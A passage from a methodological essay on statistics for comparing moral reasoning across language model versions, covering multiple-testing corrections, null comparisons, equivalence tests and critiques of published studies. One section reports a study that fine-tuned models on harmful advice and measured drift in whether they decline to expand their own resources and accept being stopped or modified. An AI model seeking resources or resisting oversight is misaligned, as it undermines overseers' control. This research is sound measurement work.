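Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any kind of dependence. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but not the negative dependence between labels. The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure extends that guarantee to any kind of dependence by dividing each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For the ten invented p-values, this sum is 2.93. The thresholds for the two smallest p-values become 0.0017 and 0.0034, and only the topic with a p-value of 0.001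 passes. Bonferroni reports more topics here, even though its guarantee is stronger. With 40 tests, Benjamini-Yekutieli can report more topics than Bonferroni only when it reports at least five.

#### Shuffling and keeping the largest result

A permutation test can use the actual dependence in the data instead of preparing for the worst case. The researcher divides the change in each share on each topic by its standard error and then proceeds as follows:

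1. Shuffle the version names among the 20 answers to each prompt, keeping each answer's label attached to it.
2. Recalculate the standardised changes for all topics and labels, and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and find the value that the largest change exceeds in only 5 percent of the shuffles.
4. Report every real change that is larger than this value.

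This method controls the family-wise error rate because a false finding requires at least one change to exceed the threshold. For 40 independent tests, it has a negligible advantage over Bonferroni, with an equivalent p-value threshold of 0.00128 instead of 0.00125. It helps when tests overlap heavily, as they do for framework labels or for two judges reading the same answers. Because the shuffling stays within prompts, the results apply only to the scenarios tested.

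### Testing in stages

A researcher can also test first whether anything has changed, then on which topics, and finally for which labels. The first test should detect changes in either direction. If the consequentialist share rises by 10 points on 20 topics and falls by 10 on the other 20, the average difference is zero. The researcher can instead add up the squared standardised changes over all topics and labels, and compare the total with its value in shuffled data. This would reveal the opposing changes, and it can also detect many small changes that are too weak to find one by one.

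Even if the first test is significant, the researcher still needs to correct the topic tests with Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg. Each topic gets one test, of whether its mix of labels has changed. Suppose New has changed drastically on euthanasia and on nothing else. The first test will almost certainly be significant, but uncorrected tests of the other 39 topics will add about two false findings.

The labels need a stricter threshold too, because the researcher looks at them only in topics that already stood out. If 4 of the 40 topics pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, one rule allows each of them an error rate of 5 percent × 4/40 = 0.5 percent. Dividing that among four labels gives each label a p-value threshold of 0.00125. If the topics are independent, this rule keeps the average error rate over the reported topics at 5 percent.

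Staged testing is common in medicine. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* found that only 85 of 300 trials corrected all their primary analyses for multiple testing. Of those 85, 19 tested in stages and 15 used the Bonferroni correction.

However, a broad opening test can hide a specific difference that the researcher had good reason to expect. Evidence for Action, a US programme that funds health research, raises this objection about differences between population groups and recommends testing expected differences directly. If New's developer has announced that it retrained the model on end-of-life questions, the researcher should name that topic in advance and test it separately.

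### The case against routine correction

Some researchers reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that they rest on a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance is the first explanation for everything. He held that science assumes nature follows regular laws, and that corrections that prevent false findings also hide real ones. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

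In a reply to Rothman, Frane points out that Bonferroni limits the chance of a false finding even when some of the differences are real, so it does not depend on the universal null hypothesis. This answers the claim about what the method assumes, but not Rothman's complaint about missed findings. In the ten-topic example, Bonferroni drops four topics that uncorrected testing would report, and some of those four could reflect real changes.

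In *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, Rubin defends a narrower version of Rothman's position. He holds that a test of one particular hypothesis needs no correction, however many other tests the study contains. This is reasonable for a claim about euthanasia if the researcher would have reported that result whatever it was. But if euthanasia is in the headline because it had the smallest of 40 p-values, different random variation could have put another topic there. The relevant error rate is then the chance that at least one topic produces a false headline, which is 87 percent for an unchanged model.

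Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, think Bonferroni makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false findings do far more harm than missed ones. But they reject the advice in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* to handle the problem by informal judgement, at least for searches through many weak possibilities, because nobody can intuitively judge how much chance contributes to the results. Genetics illustrates why the harm from false findings matters. Pawitan and Sjölander recount that few findings from early studies of individual genes held up, and that the field then accepted a significance threshold of 0.00000005 for studies that test about a million genetic variants.

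Rothman's argument against corrections is weaker for model versions than for biology. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, Rothman (2014) accepts that corrections would make sense for scientists studying random numbers. Two sets of answers from an unchanged model differ only because of random sampling. An update aimed at programming could leave moral justifications almost unchanged, and the researcher often cannot rule this out beforehand. If strong evidence already shows a broad change, Rothman's concern about missing topics that changed deserves more weight.

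### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues also doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero, but they propose a different solution. They would estimate all the topics together in a hierarchical model, such as the mixed-effects model described earlier, which pulls each topic's estimate towards the average of all topics. They call this *partial pooling*. A simple version calculates

pooled estimate = average + *B* × (topic's own estimate − average)

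*B* = variance of true differences across topics / (that variance + the topic's squared standard error)

*B* is close to 0 when most of the spread is noise and close to 1 when topics truly differ a lot, in which case each topic keeps its own estimate.

With the invented variances, the true differences have a standard deviation of 15.3 points across topics, and each topic's own estimate has a standard error of 13.7 points, so *B* is 0.56. Suppose the average difference is 4 points and one topic shows a rise of 40.

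| Method | Estimate for the topic (invented) | 95 percent interval (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The topic's own data, uncorrected | 40 points | 13 to 67 |
| Bonferroni for 40 topics | 40 points | −4 to 84 |
| Partial pooling | 24 points | 4 to 44 |

The Bonferroni correction keeps the estimate and widens the interval enough to include zero. Partial pooling moves the estimate towards the average and narrows the interval, because the other 39 topics provide information about how large such differences tend to be.

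Gelman and colleagues compared ordinary tests with partial pooling in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They simulated 1,000 studies with small true differences between schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between two schools in 47 percent of the studies, and only 63 percent of all the significant differences had the right sign. Partial pooling found significant differences in 5 percent of the studies, and 89 percent of those differences had the right sign. The simulation somewhat favours partial pooling because it drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the hierarchical model assumes.

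That assumption matters for moral topics. Suppose New has changed by 50 points on euthanasia and not at all on the other 39 topics. The variance across topics would be small, *B* would be about 0.25, and a model that assumed a bell curve would reduce an observed 50-point rise to about 13. A distribution that allows occasional extreme values would reduce it less. The researcher should therefore always show the unpooled estimates next to the pooled ones.

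Gelman and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of partial pooling. Combinations such as topic, label and temperature are harder to model, because a researcher can't treat them all as draws from one distribution. When true effects are nearly zero, as with the link between parents' looks and their children's sex, they say classical corrections "may not be such a bad idea". Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee a particular family-wise error rate. It is most useful for estimating how much each topic changed, while Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg is better for deciding which topics to list as changed.

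### Why the largest shifts are overestimates

The topic at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck. In the invented comparison, if New and Old are identical, each topic's difference has a standard error of about 8 points, and the largest rise among the 40 topics will typically be about 18 points from sampling noise alone. If the topics do differ, the largest observed rise probably combines a real rise with noise in the same direction.

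A stricter threshold reduces how often the researcher reports a change, but it makes the reported changes more exaggerated. Suppose the true rise on a topic's five scenarios is 10 points. Without correction, the researcher reports a rise only if the observed rise is at least 16 points. A Bonferroni correction for 40 topics raises that minimum to about 26, so any rise that passes is at least 2.6 times the true rise.

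Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value less than 95 percent of the time for topics chosen for their large shifts. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects 4 topics out of 10, the researcher can use 98 percent intervals for those four (100 − 5 × 4/10). For independent tests, this limits the expected proportion of intervals that miss the true value to 5 percent. The intervals are still centred on estimates that tend to be too large, so a realistic estimate requires new data or partial pooling.

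### Confirming a topic on new scenarios

Researchers can explore the data for changes nobody predicted, provided they label the results as exploratory and test them again. Fresh samples for the same five scenarios can rule out sampling noise, but not the possibility that those scenarios are unusual. To confirm a change on the topic in general, researchers need new scenarios, ideally from someone who has not seen which of the original scenarios shifted most.

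The confirmation involves fewer tests, so it needs less correction. If the researcher follows up four topics and predicts the direction of each change, each one-sided test has a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. Under the assumptions used earlier for testing one topic, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point shift would require about 111 new scenarios per topic, and a 20-point shift about 28. As after a pilot, the researcher should choose the sample size to detect the smallest shift that matters, not the shift that first drew attention to the topic.

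As in the main study, the researcher should write a plan before collecting the new answers. This plan should also name the topics and predicted directions, the label and judge, and the tests that make up the family. A dated plan lets readers see which predictions failed. Fukui recorded 12 predictions before analysing how the models' behaviour differed and published the outcome of every one, including the four the data did not support.

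De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues combined several of these safeguards when they compared 101 features of a model's writing between its first and second passes through the training dilemmas. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole dilemmas, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent, and counted a feature as replicated only if it changed consistently in all three of their training runs. Two of the runs used the same dilemmas, so their agreement is little evidence of whether other dilemmas would show the same change. The third used newly generated dilemmas, and 69 percent of the features that had changed significantly in the main run changed there too.

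## Checking the design on an unchanged model and supporting a claim of no change

A researcher can test the whole procedure, from collecting answers to calculating the p-value, with a *null comparison*, in which both sets of answers come from Old. The true difference is zero, so any change the researcher finds is a false alarm.

In the invented comparison, this takes ten more samples per prompt from Old, or 2,000 answers. The researcher treats this second set, "Old B", as if it came from a new version, with the same mixing of requests, the same judge and the same tests. One null comparison gives only one result for the overall test. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the researcher can pool Old's 20 answers to each prompt, split them at random into two sets of ten, and repeat the analysis on 1,000 such splits. About 5 percent of the splits should give a significant result. Random splits check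 only the statistics. They mix the two original sets, so the researcher still needs to compare Old with Old B to detect any difference in how those sets were collected or labelled.

### What a null comparison can reveal

A null comparison, which compares an unchanged model with itself, can reveal that sampling noise is larger than the analysis assumes. Suppose a software fault returns stored answers, so that each prompt's ten samples are only two answers, each repeated five times. An analysis that treats all ten as independent would report a change in about 28 percent of null comparisons. If the judge labels the two sets of answers at different times, the comparison can also reveal unstable scoring.

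Kaplan (2026) added a second kind of null in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. In one technique, a smaller model drafts tokens, and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Any measured loss of quality therefore pointed to a fault in the software, and the check found two such faults. If Old and New need different software, sending Old's prompts through both programs would serve the same purpose, where possible.

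Null comparisons are a poor test for the clustering error that matters most for a general claim, which is ignoring how the difference between versions varies across topics. When both sets of answers come from Old, the true difference is zero on every scenario, so there is no such variation to ignore. The analysis that treats answers as independent has a false-alarm rate of 34 percent for a general claim, but it would report a change in less than 2 percent of null comparisons, so they would not reveal the error.

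To check for this error, the researcher can take the real answers from Old and New, swap the version names in randomly chosen topics as in the sign-flip test, and run each analysis on the result. Over many rounds of swapping, the faulty analysis should give a false positive about a third of the time, and the *t*-test on topic averages about 5 percent of the time.

A null comparison also cannot detect badly chosen scenarios, because both sets use them, or a judge that is more accurate on New's style than on Old's, because neither set contains New's answers. It cannot detect drift if both sets come from the same days. Collecting them some weeks apart could reveal a change like the one in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), where a strong effect with a dated GPT-4o snapshot disappeared between May and June.

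### Testing the design on a known change

A procedure that never reported a difference would pass every null comparison. The researcher can rule this out with a *positive control*, which means making a real change and checking whether the procedure detects it. For moral justifications, the researcher can compare Old with and without a system prompt instruction to judge acts by their consequences.

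A blunt instruction may shift the share by 30 points, and detecting a shift that large is not evidence that the design can detect one of 5 points. To test for the smaller shift, the researcher can mix instructed answers with ordinary ones. If the instruction raises Old's share from 50 to 80 percent, replacing a random sixth of the ordinary answers with instructed answers to the same prompts creates a true shift of 5 points. The test for the 200 invented scenarios should detect this shift about 97 percent of the time. But instructed answers may name their moral theory openly, which makes them easier to label than answers from a version that has changed more subtly.

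Simulation can catch some faults before data collection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistic once with no true effect and once with a planted effect of known size. Another simulation showed that one simple comparison would have produced a spurious result.

A positive control does not guarantee that effect sizes measured in other conditions are right. Kaplan's study of cheaper techniques included two settings that had previously lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale, and he recorded those values as predictions. He detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted. He attributes the discrepancy to a change in how the model chose its tokens and to the addition of harder problems.

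### Kaplan's study of induced drift

Kaplan's later study of *disposition drift*, or changes in tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, is the most complete recent example of both checks. He tested the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

One set of questions tested self-interest by checking whether the model declines chances to expand its own resources and access. Another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets had 180 prompts, made from 30 scenarios phrased six ways. A third set had 35 harmful requests, each phrased one way. Every version answered every prompt twice, and a separate model labelled each answer as aligned or not.

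The repeated answers gave 40 null comparisons for each set of questions, so two of the 95 percent intervals in each set would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Two did for self-interest, one for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests. These results are reassuring but imprecise. A count of 2 in 40 is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent, and the combined count of 3 in 120 with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

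These nulls could not show whether Kaplan was right to treat paraphrases of a scenario as a cluster. In his Qwen comparisons, clustering barely changed the variance when he found almost no drift, but multiplied it by 2.4 to 3 when he found drift of 30 points or more.

The smallest drift the design could detect 80 percent of the time ranged from about 3 to 11 points on the two paraphrased sets, and from 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests. The design was most sensitive where a model nearly always gave the aligned answer, because its answers then varied little.

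To create known changes, Kaplan trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the proportion of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change a model. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
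|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75 percent dose, the same trained copy of Qwen showed a drift of 30 points with reasoning off and no detectable drift with it on. In a separate experiment, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at this dose from 21 points to 5. Reasoning also raised the share of aligned answers in every copy, which left less room for differences to show. This cannot explain the result, because the drift with reasoning on would still have been about 12 points if the harmful training had changed the log-odds of an aligned answer equally in both modes. Anyone comparing two versions in a single reasoning mode could miss a difference of similar size.

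Comparisons between servers were less reassuring. Readings of the unmodified Qwen differed between servers by up to about 3 points, and the interval for one of these differences excluded zero. That difference almost disappeared when Kaplan left out answers that took no clear position. The reasoning-on column compares copies that ran on different servers, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow.

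The study is a single-author preprint that used two small models and, for most doses, a single training run. Kaplan induced the drift himself instead of testing a developer's updates, and he measured self-interest, oversight and refusals, not moral justifications. The drifts his study could detect therefore do not carry over to framework shares. The hidden drift is a strong reason to test both reasoning modes, but it is unknown whether moral reasons behave the same way.

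### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

For moral questions in general, the invented 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.2 points and a p-value of 0.22. It would be a mistake to conclude that the versions give the same reasons, because with that standard error even a true shift of 5 points would be significant only about a third of the time. The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

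*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the minimum detectable effect, here 9.1 points, alongside every null result. This helps the reader, but the minimum detectable effect is a property of the design and does not use the observed difference.

No procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but an *equivalence test* can show that the difference is smaller than a stated bound. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. With a bound of 5 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the second checks whether they rule out a rise of 5 points or more. Both must be significant at the 5 percent level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −5 and +5.

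For Old and New, that interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 3.2, or about −1 to 9 points. The estimate is 2.8 standard errors above −5, so the data rule out a 5-point fall. But it is only 0.3 standard errors below +5 (p = 0.38), so the data do not rule out a 5-point rise. The data therefore do not show that the versions differ, or that any difference is smaller than 5 points.

Lakens describes four possible outcomes of running both an ordinary test and an equivalence test. The first two rows below are from the invented comparison, and the other rows are also invented.

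| Result (invented) | 95 percent interval | 90 percent interval | Conclusion with a 5-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, moral questions in general | −2 to 10 | −1 to 9 | Undetermined |
| 4 points, these 200 scenarios | 1.5 to 6.5 | 1.9 to 6.1 | Changed, perhaps by more than 5 points |
| 2 points, standard error 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Changed, by less than 5 points |
| 1 point, standard error 1.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No change detected, and none as large as 5 points |

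The third outcome, a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent, is common in large studies. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a bound of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages. All 12 models it tested for equivalence were within the bound, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

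#### How much data equivalence takes

If the true difference is zero, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires a standard error of 5/(1.645 + 1.28), or about 1.7 points. The invented study would need about 144 topics with five scenarios each, instead of 40. If the true difference is 2 points, it would need about 290 topics, because the true difference is then only 3 points from the bound.

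In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates such sample sizes for models that developers have compressed to lower running costs. In one example, he says that showing equivalence within 2 points requires 2,730 test items. His formula uses 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28, so it accounts for the estimate missing the bound on only one side, when it can miss on either. With 2,730 items, the chance of success is therefore 60 percent, not the stated 80, and reaching 80 percent requires about 3,780.

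The same example shows why equal averages are not enough to support a claim of no change. Two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems, but between one version and the other, 9.1 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right.

Sampling noise also flips labels, so the researcher needs to compare the results with the null comparison. If the topic differences between Old and New are spread more widely than those between Old and Old B, some topics have probably changed even though the average has not. The invented study is too small to show equivalence for individual topics, because even if a topic's observed difference were zero, the 90 percent interval for its five scenarios would extend 13 points in each direction.

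### Choosing the bound

The best basis for a bound is the smallest change that would matter to someone. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example: a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale counts as important because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that point. A researcher could show people sets of answers with different framework shares and find the smallest difference they notice. This would probably give a wide bound, since a 5-point rise adds only one consequentialist answer to a set of 20. A company that serves millions of users may care about smaller shifts than a reader would notice.

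The bound can also be based on how much the measurement varies. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a bound of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reports results for bounds of 5 and 7. For moral justifications, the bound might similarly be based on how much the share changes when someone rewords the scenarios without changing their meaning.

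If neither basis is available, Lakens suggests setting the bounds at the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. For an equivalence test in the invented study, this would be about 9.5 points. The drawback is that less sensitive studies get wider bounds.

The researcher should fix the bound and the reason for it before seeing the results. Someone who saw the interval of −1 to 9 first could choose a bound of 10 and declare Old and New equivalent. Kaplan fixed the bound before the run in his study of cheaper techniques, but not in the drift study. There he reports the smallest bound that each result would support, such as 2.9 points for the 75 percent dose with reasoning on, so readers can apply their own. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a numerical bound declared in advance.

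### When a claim of a changed framework is warranted

A statistically significant difference in a framework share is not enough to support the statement that "the moral framework changed". The shift should also meet five conditions, which the researcher sets out in advance:

1. It exceeds a stated size, so that the whole 95 percent interval lies beyond the bound and not merely beyond zero.
2. It holds across scenarios, with an interval that allows for variation between all the scenarios and topics the claim covers.
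3. It holds with a second wording and a second judge, and human labels rule out unequal judge errors as the explanation.
4. It persists within verdicts, when the researcher weights both versions to the same mix.
5. It recurs in new samples from other days and, for a general claim, on new scenarios.

*Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* calls the first condition minimum-effect testing. With a bound of 5 points and a standard error of 3.2, the observed shift must exceed 11 points to pass, and the true shift must be about 14 points for an 80 percent chance of passing. The invented 4-point difference is below that 11-point threshold, so it supports only the narrower claim about these 200 scenarios.

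*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows why the last condition is necessary. The study tested whether models reject engineering problems that have no possible solution. On 21 such problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 15 that the older Opus 4.8 did not, and the reverse happened once (corrected p = 0.0026). When the test was repeated about a day later, those counts were 2 and 0. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of all 30 problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 in the repeat. The prompts and the reported model name were the same, and Yang and Wang could not tell whether the served model had changed or was more variable than the three earlier runs had indicated.

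The gap between two versions of Claude Sonnet did recur, by 9 to 0, but on only ten problems. In a further test, the models could report a problem as "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and had to explain the defect. All four models then rejected nearly every impossible problem, and neither gap between versions was significant. A difference that depends this much on the response format is a poor basis for a general claim about the versions.

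Checking whether a difference recurs on new scenarios also corrects exaggerated estimates. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found a drop of about 18 points in self-interest, one of the two largest among seven dispositions. On newly written scenarios, the drop was 12 points.

Requiring statistical significance in every check would reject too many real changes, because five independent checks with 80 percent power each would all succeed only 33 percent of the time. A better rule is to require significance for the main result and its repetition, and a simpler standard for the rest, for example that the shift keeps its direction and at least half its size. The one-half threshold is arbitrary, but a real shift would rarely miss it by chance. If a 14-point shift were equally large in two wordings of the same 40 scenarios, with ten samples per prompt, sampling noise would make the second estimate less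 than half the first only 1 or 2 percent of the time.

A shift that fails one condition may still support a narrower claim. If it disappears when comparing only responses with the same verdict, the researcher can report that New reaches different verdicts and gives the reasons that usually accompany them. If it appears with only one judge, the researcher can report only a shift in that judge's labels until human coders resolve the disagreement between judges.

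### What a report must state

Others can check a claim about moral reasons only if the report contains the following.

| What to state | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Version names, collection dates and full requests, including system prompts and settings | Whether both versions ran under the same conditions |
| The text of every scenario and how the researcher chose it | Which moral questions the claim covers |
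| The coding scheme, the judge's instructions and the human labels for each version | Whether unequal judge errors could explain the shift |
| Refusals and unusable answers for each version | Whether missing answers changed the share |
| The numbers of topics, scenarios, wordings and samples, and the unit treated as independent | Whether the standard error fits the claim |
| A dated plan with the main outcome, the bound and its reason, and a count of all tests | Whether the researcher made choices after seeing the results |
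| The difference in percentage points, its interval and the minimum detectable shift | How large the change is, or how large a change the study could have missed |
| The results of null comparisons and positive controls | Whether the procedure stays silent without a change and detects a real one |
| Every answer, with its labels | Whether another analysis gives the same result |

The last item lets others correct a mistake. Anyone with all 4,000 labelled answers can recalculate a standard error that ignored topics, but the two overall shares of 50 and 54 percent would not be enough. Stored answers can also be rescored later. Kaplan, for example, gave his saved replies to a second judge that used a seven-point scale. Yet none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with item-by-item outputs for the tests it was based on.

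## What published comparisons of model versions can support

The published studies closest to the comparison of Old and New each record something different: a forced choice between two outcomes, a ranking of moral considerations, a rating with an optional comment, or a score on a trust benchmark. Each handles some sources of error well but not others.

### Thousands of scenarios, one choice each

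In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models randomly generated dilemmas about a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most received 50,000 or 10,000 scenarios at default settings, and OpenAI's o1 received 5,000 because of its cost. The paper does not report giving a model the same scenario more than once.

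For each of nine attributes, such as age, group size and obeying the law, the researchers calculated how much the attribute changed a group's chance of being spared. The effect runs from −1 to +1, and +1 for group size means the model always saved the larger group. They then calculated the distance between each model's nine effects and those of the people who took the original Moral Machine survey, which is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

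Updates did not consistently bring models closer to human choices. The distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The results section gives no interval or test for these changes, but the number of scenarios allows a rough estimate of their uncertainty. If a sixth of 10,000 scenarios tested each main attribute, the standard error would be at most 0.025 for an effect and at most about 0.035 for a change in distance. The rise for Llama is more than 20 times the standard error of a change. The data therefore support the study's conclusion, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that updates always help.

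Smaller changes are harder to judge from the rounded figures in the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.9 to 1.0 with its October 2024 update, but the unrounded change could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.2.

Unusually, the scenarios in this design are also a random sample from a defined population, the dilemmas the generator can produce. The result therefore extends to other dilemmas of that kind, but not to other moral questions.

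Distance from human choices is a poor measure of whether a model has changed, because two versions can differ from people in opposite directions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of −0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians with an effect of +0.7. The human value is 0.1, so this complete reversal appears as a small improvement, from a distance of 0.8 to 0.6.

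Using a single wording is a more serious weakness. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that models' answers to such dilemmas are highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings "cannot be upheld". That conclusion is too strong for the largest shifts between versions. If a version ignores the dilemma in some of its answers and picks the first label, all nine effects shrink by the same factor, provided each kind of group appears equally often under both labels.

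GPT-3.5's preference for law-abiding people fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about zero in later ones. The latest versions still favoured pedestrians with an effect of 0.6, so the factor by which this kind of label bias shrinks effects cannot have been below 0.6 for them. The bias could therefore have reduced 0.7 to about 0.4, but not to zero. Other wording effects remain possible, such as the reversal Himmelreich found in the footbridge case.

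The researchers took some of the results for older versions from their previous study, including those for one snapshot each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A change in OpenAI's servers between the two rounds of data collection could therefore be mistaken for an effect of a model update. The study also recorded only the models' choices, so the researchers would have needed explanations like those MoralLens labels to learn whether the models' reasons changed.

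### Repeated runs of five dilemmas

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) used few scenarios and repeated each one. They gave four chatbots the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral judgement develops from self-interest, through rules, to general principles. For each of five dilemmas, each chatbot chose an action, rated 12 considerations and ranked the four most important. The *postconventional score* is the percentage of the ranking given to considerations based on general principles.

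This score fell from 63.0 to 57.6 between Claude 4 and Claude 4.1, and rose from 59.4 to 63.8 between ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. Han and Chua ran all four chatbots in the last week of August 2025 with the same prompts, which largely rules out drift between data collections. Their test allows for unequal variances and adjusts for the six possible pairs of chatbots. They did not also adjust for testing four scores, although these overlap heavily.

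The text reports ten complete runs per chatbot, but the tables may summarise fewer. Eight of the 12 standard deviations published for the three basic scores are impossible with ten whole-number values, but all 12 are possible with five. With five runs, Claude's fall would still be more than six standard errors, and ChatGPT's rise would be about three.

The unit of analysis is the run, so the statistical test accounts for sampling noise and treats the five dilemmas as a fixed list. One consideration in one dilemma could produce the whole fall in Claude's score. In the usual scoring of the dilemmas, the items ranked first to fourth get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which makes 50 points over five dilemmas. If Claude 4.1 always put a rule in second place on one dilemma where Claude 4 put a principle, its score would drop by 3 points out of 50, or 6 percent. The paper does not report scores for each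 dilemma, which would show whether this happened. Even with those scores, a sign-flip test on five dilemmas could not give a p-value below 0.06.

The paper also gives no model identifiers, temperature or reasoning mode, so it is unclear exactly what it compared. Anthropic released Claude 4 in two sizes, Sonnet and Opus, but Claude 4.1 only as Opus, so the two Claude chatbots may differ in size as well as version. At launch, ChatGPT 5 switched automatically between answering directly and reasoning first. The paper's text reports that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than both Claude versions on personal interest, but its tables show a lower score for ChatGPT 5, 14.8 against 20.6 and 22.4.

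Ranking considerations is closer to giving reasons than choosing a verdict is, but the chatbot picks from a list that someone else wrote. A framework share could also change while the postconventional score stays the same, as with the stages that Jiang and colleagues used. The data do support the claim that the newer version of Claude ranked principled considerations somewhat lower on these five dilemmas in that week. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments may be the cause, but their data cannot test this.

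### Ratings with written comments

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* that people who rely on language models for decisions need to know whether a model's moral profile is stable over time. Among these studies, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* has the most relevant material on whether a model's reasons are stable over time, because it collected written comments as well as ratings.

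Peter Kirgis, its author, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's answers. Each model rated how wrong each behaviour was from 0 to 4 and could add an explanation. The descriptions come from a published survey of Americans based on *moral foundations theory*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed to sort moral intuitions into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis used default settings and sent every question separately, so earlier questions could not influence later answers.

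For most models, he averaged ten answers per question. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he instead multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. He did not divide by the total probability of the three, so if they cover 95 percent of the probability and average a rating of 3, the formula gives 2.85. The error is probably small, but it affects only some models, so a comparison of GPT-4o with o3-mini, for instance, would mix a change of model with a change of method.

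Kirgis reports that larger and more capable models moved further from the average American, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models were closer to human choices. Both findings can be true because Kirgis compared ratings of everyday misconduct with an American sample, while bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared choices about car crashes with a different survey. A claim that a model is "closer to people" is therefore meaningful only if it names the test and the people.

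The evidence for Kirgis's trend is a plot of the two directions in which the models' ratings varied most, and it shows no uncertainty around any model's position. Size and version also change together. His four Anthropic models are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only the last two are successive versions of the same product. He gives 95 percent intervals for each company's average difference from the human ratings, but these averages combine a company's models, so they cannot show whether one version differs from the next. The trend is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a study that compares matched versions.

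Kirgis analysed the comments with FrameAxis, a method that represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Opposed words such as "loyalty" and "betrayal" define a line through this space, and the method calculates how strongly the words in a comment align with that line. Scoring doesn't require a judge model, and the same comment always gets the same score.

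However, it measures vocabulary, so a comment that says "this is not a matter of loyalty" contains loyalty language even though the comment rejects loyalty as a reason. Models from different companies seem to use different moral words in their comments, in a pattern that Kirgis finds strikingly similar to the one in the ratings. To count the main reasons in Old's and New's answers, a researcher would still need framework labels. The comments would be good material for labeling because every model explained its ratings of the same 116 descriptions.

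### Comparing drift with a simulated reference

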